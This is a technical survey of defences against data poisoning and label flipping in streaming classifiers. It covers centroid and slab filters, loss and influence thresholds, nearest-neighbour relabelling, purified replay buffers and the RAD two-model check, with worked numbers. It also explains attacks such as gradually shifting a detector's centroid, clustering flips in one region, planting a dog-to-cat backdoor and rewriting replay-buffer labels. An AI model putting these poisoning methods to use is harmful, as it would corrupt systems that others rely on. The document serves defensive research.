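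Wang and colleagues found the slab filter more effective than limits on the norm or on the distance to the centroid when crafted examples made up 10% of a stream, but they computed the centroids from clean data. A defender might instead have to estimate them from a stream in which an attacker has randomly flipped 20% of the labels. If the classes are equally common, each centroid then moves a fifth of the way towards the other, which in the example above puts them at (2.2, 0.6) and (−0.2, −0.6). The flipped label at (2, 2) now scores 8.4 instead of 18, and the filter accepts it. Lowering the threshold only partly solves this, because the difference between the scores of correct and flipped labels has shrunk to 36% of its former size, while the scatter of clean scores has shrunk only to 60%.

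Deliberate attacks on the centroids can do more damage. When Steinhardt and colleagues let the defender estimate the centroids from poisoned data, an attacker who added examples equal to 30% of the clean data raised the error on the digits to 40%.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied how an attacker can move the centroid of a detector that learns from streaming data. Their detector learns what normal web traffic looks like, without class labels, and accepts anything within a fixed radius of the centroid. Each accepted example moves the centroid slightly. The attacker crafts examples that lie just inside the radius, in the direction of the malicious input that the attacker wants the detector to eventually accept.

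The speed of this attack depends on how much past data the detector keeps. If it always averages 1,000 examples, each attack example moves the centroid by about a thousandth of the radius, so an attacker who controls all the traffic can move it five radii with about 5,000 examples. If the detector started with 1,000 examples and never discards any, the same shift takes about 147,000, because each new example counts for less than the last. But keeping every example also makes the detector very slow to adapt to real change. Kloft and Laskov's main remedy was to limit the attacker's share of the traffic, which puts a strict upper bound on how far the centroid can move.

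### The probability of the given label

The slab filter's direction can come from a trained classifier instead of the centroids. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) point out in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that, for a linear model, rejecting examples with high loss is much like using a slab filter with a learned direction. In logistic regression, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label, so setting a maximum loss is the same as setting a minimum probability.

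In 2019, Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, applied this idea to a streaming classifier. Before each update, their rule looks up the probability that the current model gives to the arriving label, and skips the example if it is too low:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t \quad \text{if} \quad P_{\theta_t}(y_t \mid x_t) < 0.1$$

They tested the rule on a logistic regression that learned the ten MNIST digits in batches of 32. The attacker altered images to make the model confuse 6 with 9, while each poisoned image kept a label fixed in advance. Without a defence, a poisoning level of 10% raised the error between the two digits from 12% to 25%. With the rule, the attack had no visible effect, and the rule did no visible harm when there was no attack.

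Collinge and colleagues call these results preliminary. The data came from a stored collection, and their attack did not take the rejection rule into account. They expect the rule to force attackers into subtler and more persistent attacks. Koh and colleagues had already shown that subtler attacks are possible with a fixed training set. Their attacker first chose a bad model, then crafted examples with a low loss under that model. With such attacks, they raised the error on a spam dataset from 3% to 24% by adding 3% poisoned data, despite filters based on loss, centroids and nearest neighbours.

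With two classes, the rule rejects a pure label flip only if the model gives the true label a probability above 0.9, which leaves the flipped label below 0.1. In the worked example with a score of 2, the model's confidence is 88%, so the flipped label has a probability of 0.12 and the model learns it. Under the logistic formula, a flipped label at a confidence of exactly 90% causes a step nine times as long as the correct label would. The rule therefore blocks the flips that take longest to undo, such as the one at a margin of 4 that needed about 45 clean copies, and accepts those that cause a step at most nine times as long as the correct label would.

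The rule also depends on how well trained the model is. An untrained classifier with ten classes gives each label a probability of 0.1, exactly at the threshold, so small early errors would push some correct labels below it. Collinge and colleagues assume the model is fairly stable before the filter starts. They also recommend a separate rejection mechanism for each class, to catch attacks on a single class.

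### Influence on the parameters

Influence estimates how far the trained weights would move if one example counted for slightly more. It answers a question close to the one behind Reject On Negative Impact without retraining the model, and Paudice and colleagues describe it as the more scalable option. For logistic regression, the score splits into two factors:

$$\lVert H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta,x,y) \rVert = \big(1-P_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\,\lVert H^{-1}x \rVert$$

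The left factor is large when the label is far from the model's prediction. The right factor is large when the features are unusual, because little of the earlier data constrains the corresponding weights.

Unusual features can therefore make a correct label look more suspicious than a flipped one. For example, a spam filter might have two word features that never appear together, one present in 80% of messages and the other in 4%, and be 88% confident about every message. A flipped label on a message with the common word then has an influence of about 10, while a correct label on a message with the rare word has an influence of about 28. Any influence threshold that rejects the flipped label would also reject the correctly labelled message, which is the data most needed to learn about the rare word.

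Seetharaman, Malaviya and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Based Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning*, combined influence with the slab filter:

1. Compute the class centroids and the slab limits from data collected before the stream begins.
2. Reject an arriving example if it falls outside the slab.
3. Compute the influence of each remaining example.
4. Compare it with the average influence of recent examples, over a window whose length the researchers tuned.
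5. If the influence is at or above that average, alter the example's features by gradient descent to reduce it.
6. Update the model on the altered example, with its label unchanged.

The defence changes an example's features but not its label, so if an attacker has flipped the label, the model still learns the false one. The new features reduce the false label's effect. Under the formula, they can do this by moving towards zero or to a point where the model already predicts that label. The defence also changes clean examples whenever their influence reaches the recent average, which will often happen even without an attack.

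Seetharaman and colleagues tested the defence on six stored datasets, one example at a time, against attackers who crafted features to do harm. One was the simplistic attack from Wang and colleagues, which steers the weights towards a target, and the other was Collinge and colleagues' attack. The researchers tried three constant learning rates and an "optimal" setting from a standard software library. At a poisoning budget of 10% of the training data, adding the influence step to the slab filter improved accuracy in 20 of 48 comparisons, reduced it in nine and made no difference in 19. Many of the changes were tiny, but a few were very large. This table gives accuracy with the slab filter alone, then with the influence step added:

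| Dataset, attack and learning rate | 5% budget | 10% budget | 15% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 or 7, Collinge attack, optimal | 0.58 → 0.92 | 0.58 → 0.92 | 0.58 → 0.92 |
| MNIST 1 or 7, simplistic attack, optimal | 0.77 → 0.82 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.62 → 0.76 |
| Banknote, simplistic attack, 0.09 | 0.86 → 0.62 | 0.76 → 0.58 | 0.69 → 0.55 |

The largest gain, from 0.58 to 0.92, is hard to attribute to better resistance to poisoning. Accuracy was the same at all three budgets, and Seetharaman and colleagues report that few or none of this attack's poisoned examples passed the slab filter. If almost no poison reached the model, something else must explain much of the low score, perhaps the learning rate or the loss of clean data. The simplistic attack gives better evidence because accuracy falls as its budget rises. Under that attack, the influence step raised accuracy by 5 to 14 points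 on the digits but lowered it by 14 to 24 points on the banknote data.

The slab filter also removed between 2% and 57% of clean examples, depending on the dataset, yet it let through nearly all the poison from the simplistic attack. The attacker had placed the poisoned examples inside the slab, while many clean ones fell outside it. A label-only attacker can't place examples so precisely, so the filter may detect plain label flips better than these results suggest, but the loss of clean data doesn't depend on the kind of attack.

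Seetharaman and colleagues also tried both steps on synthetic data without poison. The classifier's accuracy was 76% on 100 training examples. It fell to 68% after the slab filter and to 66% after the influence step, so most of the loss came from discarding examples and the rest from altering them. This was a single small dataset, and the final drop of two percentage points amounts to about two examples.

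### When the model is already wrong

Filters based on probability or influence assess each label using the model they are supposed to protect. Once that model is wrong, false labels fit its predictions better than correct ones do, so the filter accepts examples that keep the model wrong and rejects those that would correct it.

This can happen under the 0.1 rule in the model with a single weight, a feature of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1. At a weight of 1, the model gives a flipped label a probability of 0.12, so the filter accepts it. Seven flips in a row push the weight just below zero and reverse the decision. The model can still recover at that point, because it gives the correct label a probability of nearly one half and would learn from it. After 32 flips in a row, the weight drops below −1.1 and the probability of the correct label falls below 0.1. From then on, the filter accepts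 every flipped label and rejects every correct one, even after the attack ends.

If the weight had started at 1.1 or above, the filter would have rejected all the flips. The rule thus protects any decision the model is more than 90% confident in, whether it is right or wrong. A real stream contains clean examples between the flips, which makes the reversal harder, and in a model with many weights, other accepted examples may pull the decision back. But an attacker can poison the data before the filter starts, or wait for a genuine change to make the model wrong.

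A lower probability threshold makes it easier for the model to recover but accepts more poisoned examples. Collinge and colleagues warn that a high threshold stops the model from adapting to natural drift. Influence scores have the same problem, because a correct label gets a high score if the model assigns it a low probability. In Seetharaman and colleagues' defence, the model would still learn from such an example, but only after the algorithm had altered its features to reduce its effect.

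Filters with fixed centroids avoid this loop because their scores don't depend on the model's current weights, but the centroids go out of date as the data drift. Centroids that follow accepted examples can recreate the loop more slowly, as Kloft and Laskov's attack shows. Reject On Negative Impact scores a message by its effect on held-back mail, so it can accept a label that contradicts the current model, provided that the held-back mail is clean and still representative. Collinge and colleagues' other defence, which blends a fast learner with a slow one, never discards an example and so keeps learning from correct labels.

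## Correcting labels from similar examples and from held-back data

Rejecting an example with a suspicious label also discards its features, which may be good. Relabelling keeps the features but requires separate evidence of the true label. The labels of similar examples are the simplest source of that evidence.

Paudice and colleagues, who had criticised Reject On Negative Impact for scaling poorly, proposed this procedure for each example in a fixed training set:

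1. Find the example's $k$ nearest neighbours among the other training examples, using Euclidean distance.
2. Calculate the share of those neighbours that carry the most common label.
3. If the share is at least $\eta$, a number between 0.5 and 1, give the example that label.
4. Otherwise, keep the label it arrived with.

The defender can repeat the pass until no label changes. The procedure doesn't use the classifier's predictions, so errors in those predictions can't cause the defender to keep labels that reinforce them.

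Paudice and colleagues tested it on a linear classifier with two classes. Their attacker changed labels only and chose them to do harm: it tried every possible flip, retrained the classifier each time, kept the flip that raised the loss most, and started again. They plot the error rates as graphs, and describe the effect of flipping 20% of the labels as follows:

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Error without correction | Error with correction |
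|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 30 | 2.8 times the clean error | Similar to the clean error |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 6.0 times | Very slightly above the clean error |
| Spambase | 4,100 | 54 | 4.5 times | Similar to the clean error |

Each classifier trained on only 100 examples, so 20% poisoning meant 20 flipped labels. The defender used another 100 trusted examples to choose $k$. The results are averages over ten random splits. Without an attack, the correction made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some clean labels.

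The main experiments set $\eta$ to 0.5. With two classes, the most common label always covers at least half the neighbours, so this setting replaces every label with the neighbours' majority vote and ignores the label that arrived. The linear classifier in effect learns to copy a nearest-neighbour classifier. The results show that this can work well, but they are weaker evidence about a defence that changes only the most suspicious labels. In a test on the breast cancer data with $k = 10$, raising $\eta$ made the defence weaker under attack and slightly less harmful without one. Larger values of $k$ helped when many labels were wrong, and smaller values did slightly better when few were.

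The procedure is suited to countering this attacker because the most damaging flips tend to be far from the decision boundary, surrounded by correctly labelled examples. Paudice and colleagues left subtler attacks to future work, including flips chosen to avoid detection and flips that support one another.

### An example with ten neighbours

Suppose the defence looks at ten neighbours and changes a label only if at least eight of them agree on a different one. Suppose also that the arriving example and all ten neighbours truly belong to the same class, and that an attacker has flipped each neighbour's label independently with probability $p$. The defence corrects a flipped label if at least eight neighbours still have their true label, which gives a detection rate of

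$$r = \sum_{j=8}^{10}\binom{10}{j}(1-p)^j\,p^{10-j}$$

At $p = 0.1$ the three terms are 0.194, 0.387 and 0.349, which add up to 0.93. A clean label is wrongly changed only if at least eight neighbours have flipped labels, so swapping $p$ and $1-p$ in the formula gives the false-alarm rate $f$. The last column applies both rates to 1,000 arriving examples with the same share of flips:

| Flipped labels | Flipped label corrected | Clean label wrongly changed | Wrong labels per 1,000, before and after |
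|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.0000004 | 100 → 7 |
| 30% | 0.38 | 0.0016 | 300 → 186 |
| 60% | 0.012 | 0.17 | 600 → 660 |

When 10% of labels are flipped, the defence works almost perfectly. At 30% it misses most of the flips but still does very little harm. At 60% the neighbours usually have the attacker's label, so correction creates more wrong labels than it removes.

An attacker can reach the last row by flipping 60% of the labels in one region rather than 60% of the whole stream. If the defence stores 1,000 examples and 50 of them lie in the region the attacker targets, 30 flips there are enough, for an overall poisoning level of only 3%. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) gives a method for finding such flips in a fixed set of points with two classes. The attacker may flip at most $m$ labels and wants as many points as possible to receive the wrong majority vote from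 their neighbours. The method's choice of flips is provably close to the best possible. It targets nearest-neighbour classifiers, but a defence that relabels by the same vote would make the same mistakes.

Requiring fewer neighbours to agree would help against random flips. If only six out of ten had to agree, the defence would correct 85% of flipped labels at $p = 0.3$ and wrongly change 4.7% of clean ones, leaving about 78 wrong labels per 1,000 instead of 186. Adding neighbours without lowering the required share can weaken the defence. With a very large $k$, the share of correctly labelled neighbours settles at $1-p$, so an 80% agreement rule would catch nearly all flips when $p$ is below 0.2 and almost none when it is above.

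The assumption that all the neighbours belong to one class fails wherever classes overlap. In a region where 70% of examples are harmless and 30% are malicious, even without an attacker, a correctly labelled malicious example has at least eight harmless neighbours with probability 0.38. The defence would therefore relabel more than a third of the malicious examples there as harmless. Requiring only six neighbours to agree would raise this to 85%. Paudice and colleagues expected false corrections to affect both classes about equally, which is plausible for their fairly balanced datasets. In a stream where one class is rare, most false corrections would affect the rare class.

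### What a streaming version needs

Paudice and colleagues could compare each example with the whole training set, including examples collected later. A streaming version can use only earlier examples, and it can't keep them all. The obvious solution is to store a sliding window of recent examples. *Evaluating k-NN in the Classification of Data Streams with Concept Drift* (2022) describes nearest-neighbour classifiers that work from such a store under limits on time and memory. One of them, SAM-kNN, keeps a short-term memory for current patterns and a long-term memory for older ones.

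The defender must also decide whether the window should store labels as they arrived or as the defence corrected them. Under random flips, storing corrected labels leaves far fewer errors. Suppose the window is refilled in complete batches, the first batch has 30% wrong labels, and the attacker flips 30% of the labels in each later batch. With the eight-out-of-ten rule, the share of wrong labels in the window falls to 19% after the first refill, 8% after the second and about 1% after the third, because each corrected batch gives the next one neighbours with more accurate labels. If the window kept the labels as they arrived, the share of wrong labels that the classifier learns from would stay at 19%.

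The same feedback is dangerous in a region where the attacker flips 60% of the labels. If the defence stores the corrected labels, the share of labels that are wrong after correction rises to 66%, then to 71%, and eventually to nearly 100%. Storing the original labels instead keeps that share at 66%.

Real drift causes a similar problem without an attacker. Suppose the true class of every example in a region suddenly changes, and the window holds 1,000 examples from that region. If the window stores labels as they arrived, the defence at first changes almost every new label back to the old class, and it makes about 270 false corrections before the old examples have all left. If the window stores corrected labels, the defence never adapts. The first new example has ten neighbours with the old label, so the defence stores it with the old label, then does the same to the next one. Keeping a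 separate copy of the labels as they arrived would at least let an operator discover the false corrections later and undo them.

The defence can also wrongly relabel new kinds of example. The first sample of a new malware family still has ten nearest neighbours, however distant, and they may all be harmless programs. Ignoring neighbours beyond a maximum distance would prevent the defence from relabelling such a sample on irrelevant evidence.

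If one feature's range grows over time, it can dominate the Euclidean distance, so new and stored examples need to be rescaled in the same way. Irrelevant features also make near and far examples harder to tell apart, as they do for filters based on centroids.

Neural networks can get around this problem because distances between their internal features often reflect meaning better than distances between raw pixels or bytes. But a network trained on poisoned labels may place the poisoned examples close to the class that the attacker chose. Dey and Islam (2026) measured this effect in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. Their attacker changed 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a fixed dataset, without changing the images. The attacker chose which labels to flip so as to plant a backdoor that would make the classifier label dogs as cats when the pictures carried a hidden pattern. Each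 image's suspicion score was the share of its 20 nearest neighbours with a different label.

With features from the poisoned network, a randomly chosen flipped example scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one only 54.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 96.7% with features from DINOv2, a public image network that had not been trained on the labels. A network of the same kind as the poisoned one, but trained on clean labels, reached 99.5%, so the poisoned labels had spoiled the features. A fixed network also has an advantage in a stream because features stored last week remain comparable with today's, though its features may become less useful as the data drift.

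Even at 96.7%, the defence didn't stop the attack. When Dey and Islam deleted the 2,728 images with the highest neighbour scores, the backdoor's success rate on the test images fell only from about 95% to 53.6%. They didn't try relabelling. The overlap between the classes helped the attacker. For 265 dog pictures, at least half of the neighbours were labelled "cat", so labelling those dogs as cats would look normal. No truck picture looked this much like a deer, and in that case the same kind of deletion reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99.7% to 8.6%. The neighbour score was hard to evade even for an attacker who knew the defence. Under the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could hide only five flipped labels from it, compared with 579 from a score based on class averages.

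Finally, the search has to be fast enough. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) argues that some simple earlier defences scale poorly to large or high-dimensional datasets. In a stream, the window limits how many stored examples have to be searched. Comparing an arriving example with 100,000 stored ones takes about 10 million multiplications if each has 100 features. At 560,000 malware samples a day, or about 6.5 a second, an ordinary computer could do this without any special method.

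Faster streams and longer windows need an index that finds approximate neighbours without checking every stored example. Many such indexes link each example to its neighbours in a graph, so adding an example requires a search. *Slipstream* (Yang, 2026) shortens this search by starting from promising candidates found during the previous insertion, since consecutive items in a stream are often similar. *Online K-d tree for approximate neighborhood search in data streams* (2026) uses a tree instead. Neither index was designed to defend against poisoning, but a vote among ten neighbours should tolerate an occasional missed one.

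### Holding examples back until they can be checked

A defence can judge labels better if it waits, because later examples supply more evidence and, in some fields, the labels themselves improve. *SEED* (2026), a malware detector that keeps learning, delays adding samples to its replay buffer for one, three or 11 months, assuming their labels will become more accurate in the meantime. But waiting doesn't help if the attacker's label is never revised.

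Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay*, proposed a method that waits for a few hundred examples instead of months. It belongs to continual learning, which tries to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Arriving examples first enter a delayed buffer. When the buffer is full, the method does the following:

1. Train a network on the images in the delayed buffer without using their labels. The network learns to recognise two altered versions of one image as similar.
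2. For each labelled class, connect its examples in a graph, with stronger links between images that have more similar features.
3. Calculate each example's centrality, which is high if it has strong links to other central examples.
4. Turn centrality into a probability that the label is clean, by fitting one distribution to the high scores and another to the low ones. Repeat this on five randomly thinned graphs to make the result more reliable.
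5. Move examples into a second, purified buffer according to that probability.
6. Train the main network on the images in both buffers, again without labels, and empty the delayed buffer.

Labels affect only the classifier, which the method trains on the purified buffer when someone needs predictions. The main network can therefore learn even from images with false labels. The method filters out suspicious labels but does not correct them.

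Kim and colleagues split stored image datasets into a sequence of tasks, with two new classes in each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and passed through the data once. They changed labels only, either to a class drawn uniformly at random or to a similar class, such as cat to dog. No attacker chose the flips. Accuracy with uniformly random noise, in per cent, was:

| Dataset and method | 20% noise | 40% | 60% |
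|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary replay | 58.6 | 41.8 | 27.2 |
| MNIST, ordinary replay with label repair | 67.4 | 46.0 | 23.6 |
| MNIST, Self-Purified Replay | 85.4 | 86.7 | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary replay | 19.6 | 18.5 | 16.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary replay with label repair | 23.0 | 19.3 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Self-Purified Replay | 43.9 | 43.0 | 40.0 |

The label repair method here is PENCIL, which was designed for fixed datasets and learns corrected labels along with the model. It helped a little at 20% noise but made results worse on MNIST at 60%. Kim and colleagues suggest that such methods need far more data than a small buffer provides. The buffers held 300 examples for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10.

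Self-Purified Replay was very stable as the noise increased, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still far below the 84.7% that a network reached with ordinary training on all the clean data. The filter removed between 93% and 96.5% of the false labels on MNIST, but only 54% to 76% on CIFAR-10. The filter can also discard too much data. On WebVision, a collection of web images with naturally occurring errors, using the filter lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 40.0%.

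The filter assumes that correctly labelled examples form the largest cluster in each class. This usually holds because random errors are spread out. An attacker could try to violate this assumption by giving many similar items the same false label, especially in a rare class with few genuine examples in the delayed buffer. The experiments don't test this attack.

### Correcting labels in a small memory

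A year later, *Online Continual Learning on a Contaminated Data Stream with Blurry Task Boundaries* (Bang, Koh and colleagues, 2022) introduced PuriDivER, which does correct labels. The name refers to purity and diversity, the two qualities that the method is meant to balance when selecting which examples to keep in memory. Examples with a low loss are more likely to have correct labels, but they tend to resemble one another. A memory chosen for variety alone would fill up with mislabelled examples, because they look unusual.

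PuriDivER therefore gives each example a score and discards the one with the highest score whenever the memory is full:

$$S = (1-\alpha)\,\ell(x,y) + \alpha\,\overline{\cos}(x, M_y)$$

The first term is the loss, and the second is the example's average similarity to $M_y$, the examples in memory with the same label. The weight $\alpha$ is half the smaller of 1 and the inverse of the current batch's average loss. When that average loss rises above 1, perhaps because many labels are wrong, $\alpha$ falls and purity counts for more.

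The method then sorts the examples in memory into three groups. It treats the labels of low-loss examples as correct. It relabels high-loss examples for which the model makes a confident prediction. It ignores the labels of the remaining examples and uses them for semi-supervised learning, which trains the model to give the same prediction for a slightly altered and a heavily altered version of an image.

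The relabelling is gradual. Suppose the given label is "cat", the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "cat" 0.1, and the method puts a weight of 0.8 on the model's prediction. The new label is then 72% dog and 28% cat. PuriDivER sorts the memory again in every training round, so it can reverse a bad correction if the model's prediction changes.

Bang and colleagues again used stored image datasets, arranged so that old classes could reappear in later tasks. The model saw the stream once but trained on its small memory for 256 rounds. It also learned from each arriving batch with the labels as given, before any sorting, so the design repairs the effect of false labels but doesn't keep them out. At 20%, 40% and 60% random noise, PuriDivER scored 61.3%, 59.2% and 52.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 54.5%, 39.2% and 28.7% for a randomly chosen memory. These figures aren't comparable with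 Kim and colleagues' results because the tasks were arranged differently.

Bang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what relabelling contributed. Every version in this table used PuriDivER's memory, and the accuracies are in per cent:

| Treatment of doubtful labels | CIFAR-10, 20% noise | 40% | 60% | CIFAR-100, 20% noise | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 61.8 | 55.4 | 46.9 | 33.1 | 26.8 | 18.6 |
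| Relabelling only | 57.7 | 55.4 | 44.1 | 34.7 | 31.5 | 26.2 |
| Semi-supervised learning only | 48.6 | 46.2 | 31.3 | 31.7 | 24.3 | 18.1 |
| Both | 61.3 | 59.2 | 52.4 | 35.6 | 33.4 | 28.8 |

On CIFAR-10, relabelling alone lowered accuracy at two of the three noise levels. Bang and colleagues attribute this to false corrections but don't report how many there were. On CIFAR-100, relabelling alone helped at every level, so their remark that it often fails applies mainly to CIFAR-10. Combining relabelling with semi-supervised learning worked better, probably because the method no longer had to treat every doubtful label in the same way. At 20% noise on CIFAR-10, even the combination did no better than leaving the labels unchanged.

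The noise was random here too, though in some tests every wrong label came from a class similar to the true one, which is closer to what an attacker might do. At 40% noise, relabelling and semi-supervised learning together helped less in those tests, adding 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 compared with 3.8 under uniformly random noise. At 20% they helped slightly more, adding 1.0 points compared with a loss of 0.5. PuriDivER also takes its corrections from the model it is meant to protect, so it can repeat that model's mistakes. Consulting a second model is one way to reduce this risk.

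### When the attacker relabels the memory

Both methods assume that a label stays the same once it is in memory. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, which warned about corrupted replay buffers, also tested what happens when an attacker can write to one. The study used 1.1 million stored records of network traffic, divided into harmless traffic and seven kinds of attack. The model learned two classes in each of four stages. After each stage, it kept 1%, 5% or 10% of each class's training records and replayed them during later stages.

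The attacker changed only labels. After every stage, they gave every record in the buffer a different label, drawn at random from the other classes stored there. The researchers use "poison rate" to mean the buffer size, which was 1%, 5% or 10%, so 100% of the labels in the buffer were flipped at every poison rate.

With a clean buffer, the model was 99.95% accurate. With a poisoned one, its accuracy was 0.53% at the smallest buffer size and 0.52% at the other two, about the same as a model without replay (0.52%). The two classes from the last stage also make up 0.52% of the test records, so these low scores are consistent with a model that recognises only what it learned most recently.

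The researchers conclude that the poisoned model assigned almost everything to a single class, but the F1 scores they report don't fit this. A class's F1 score combines the share of its members that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. The average over the eight classes was about 0.21 with the smallest poisoned buffer and 0.001 without replay. A model would average roughly 0.21 if it recognised the two newest classes fairly well and misclassified almost everything else, while spreading its errors over several classes.

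The 1% buffer made up a much larger share of the training data in some stages than in others. Judging from the class sizes, the flipped records were about 4% of the data in the second stage, 45% in the third and 66% in the fourth, when the new classes were rare. At every stage after the first, they were the only evidence about the older classes. The experiment used one dataset and one random seed, and trained for up to 100 rounds per stage, so it wasn't a one-pass stream. It didn't test a defence or a partly poisoned buffer, so we can't tell how few flips would cause serious damage.

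Neighbour voting inside this buffer couldn't have recovered the labels, because every stored label was wrong. Protecting the buffer against unauthorised changes would be simpler and more effective. For example, a system could keep a signed copy of each label when it is stored, then compare the label in the buffer with that copy before replay. This wouldn't catch labels that were already false when they arrived, so incoming labels still have to be checked.

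The collapse in accuracy was obvious, but overall accuracy stayed above 97% in a second experiment, where the attacker changed timing features as well as labels to teach the model that traffic with a certain rhythm was harmless. The researchers estimated the share of attacks with that rhythm that the model let through. The estimate was at least 95% in the cases where it was valid, but in three of nine cases it exceeded 100%, which is impossible. The researchers attribute this to very small samples and to records altered in earlier stages.

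### Recent work on correcting labels during streaming

Very little work from 2025 or 2026 addresses correcting labels while a classifier learns from a stream. *Reinforced Interactive Continual Learning via Real-time Noisy Human Feedback* (2025) observes that label-correction methods typically assume a dataset prepared in advance. Most of the closest recent studies handle suspicious labels in other ways rather than correcting them, and they use noise that no attacker chose.

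Like neighbour relabelling, *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (2026) uses information from neighbouring examples, but it does so to choose which stored examples to replay and leaves their labels unchanged. In single-pass training with up to 60% random label noise, this improved three existing replay methods on both datasets when the noise was moderate or high. With cleaner labels, the benefit depended on the method. *ErrorEraser* (2025) looks for labels that don't fit the distribution of the data, then tries to remove what the model has learned from them. This could help when a flipped label is discovered too late for correcting the stored label to be enough.

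*DE-Venus* (2026) corrects labels during training, but for language models that answer the same questions repeatedly. It keeps the given answers during an initial phase, then tracks the model's most common answer to each question. It considers replacing the given answer with the most common one only if the most common answer has stayed the same over recent training and the model is producing it increasingly often. A later version also requires the new answer to be reliable and to beat the old one by a set margin. A streaming classifier that sees each example once can't collect this history, though it could do so for examples in a replay buffer.

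Nwokoye and colleagues did use streaming classifiers and deliberate label flips, but the flips were random and the defence was adversarial training. The defence applied the attack again to a copy of each training batch, then trained the classifier on both the batch and the copy. The results look strange, because the defence lowered the accuracy of the streaming random patches classifier from 93.6% to 11.2% when no labels were poisoned, but raised it from 5.5% to 90.6% when all of them were.

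If there are two classes, a likely explanation is that flipping a label twice restores it. The extra copies have false labels when the original labels are clean, and true labels when the attacker has flipped every original label. In both cases the classifier trains on equal numbers of true and false labels, so the outcome may depend on which copy it learns last. The other four classifiers didn't follow this pattern consistently, and a plain Hoeffding tree with the defence was only 5.8% accurate at all three reported poisoning levels, including zero.

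## Checking labels with a second model and a trusted annotator

A defence can check a label against the labels of similar examples, as neighbour voting does, or against a second model's prediction. If the label and the prediction disagree, it can ask a person to decide. *RAD* (Zhao, Birke and colleagues, 2019) uses both a second model and a person in this way for robust anomaly detection on streaming data.

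### One batch in RAD

RAD trains two models. The label model checks the arriving labels, and the classifier does the job that the operator actually needs. In the main experiments the label model was a small neural network, and the classifier took a vote among five nearest neighbours. Both started from 6,000 correctly labelled examples. One task was to predict whether a computing task in a Google cluster would finish, fail, or be evicted or killed. The data arrived in batches of 600, which RAD processes like this:

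1. The label model predicts a class for each example from its features.
2. If the prediction matches the arriving label, RAD marks the example as clean. Otherwise, it discards the example.
3. RAD adds the clean examples to those it kept from earlier batches.
4. It retrains the classifier and the label model on the enlarged set.

Suppose the label model is right about 85% of examples, and 30% of labels have been replaced at random by one of the other three classes. Of the 420 correct labels in a batch, RAD keeps 357. A wrong label passes only if the model makes a mistake and happens to choose the same wrong class, which has a probability of 0.15 / 3 = 0.05. RAD therefore keeps 9 of the 180 wrong labels, and only 2.5% of what it learns from is mislabelled. In general, for a model with accuracy $A$ and $K$ classes, random noise gives

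$$r = 1-\frac{1-A}{K-1}, \qquad f = 1-A$$

With two classes, the detection rate $r$ drops to 0.85 and 27 wrong labels pass the filter instead of 9. Zhao and colleagues used 4 to 100 classes, so their tests were easier for the filter than two-class label flips would be.

The design also has a weakness that this calculation doesn't show. RAD keeps an arriving label only if the label model predicted it, so neither model learns from a new label that contradicts the label model's prediction. Filters based on the model's own probabilities have the same feedback loop. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a version of it when they warn that the classifier may overfit to the label model.

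### Voting, combined predictions and queries

The 2019 paper already included several extensions. RAD Voting checks the classifier's prediction for each example that the label model would discard. If the prediction matches the arriving label, RAD keeps the example. If both models predict the same different class, RAD relabels it. RAD sets the rest aside and re-examines some of them later, when the models may have improved. RAD Active Learning doesn't relabel examples itself, but sends them to an annotator when neither model's prediction matches the label. RAD Slim saves computation on images by using a single model, and sends an example to the annotator when that model's prediction differs from the label.

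Two years later, *Enhancing Robustness of On-line Learning Models on Highly Noisy Data* (Zhao, Birke and colleagues, 2021) also combined the two models' predictions. When the models disagree about a new item, the system multiplies each model's confidence by that model's latest test accuracy and uses the prediction with the higher result. This requires clean test data while the system is running.

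Both papers changed labels only, chose the wrong ones at random, and fed stored datasets to the models in batches. Besides the cluster tasks, they used network traffic from an infected thermostat, with ten kinds of attack plus harmless traffic. The 2021 accuracies, averaged over three runs, were as follows, in per cent:

| Method | Cluster, 30% noise | Cluster, 40% | Thermostat, 30% | Thermostat, 40% |
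|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleansing, nearest neighbours | 77.4 | 71.0 | 95.5 | 92.3 |
| No cleansing, neural network | 83.5 | 83.4 | 90.0 | 89.6 |
| No cleansing, both combined | 81.5 | 74.9 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
| RAD | 85.5 | 85.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RAD Voting | 86.0 | 85.7 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| RAD Active Learning | 90.8 | 90.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| All labels correct, both combined | 91.1 | 91.1 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

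The 14-point gain for RAD in the paper's summary, on the cluster data at 40% noise, is measured against the nearest-neighbour model. The neural network without any cleansing was only 1.7 points behind RAD. On the thermostat data, the reported gain is seven points, but the gain over the two unfiltered models combined is only 1.4. Cleansing helped, but much of the reported improvement came from using a better model.

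Voting added less than a point. On the cluster data, it let RAD train on far more examples, but a smaller share of them had true labels. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to cases where both models predicted the same wrong class, which then replaced the arriving label. They don't report how many of the replaced labels had been correct, so we can't calculate the rate of false corrections.

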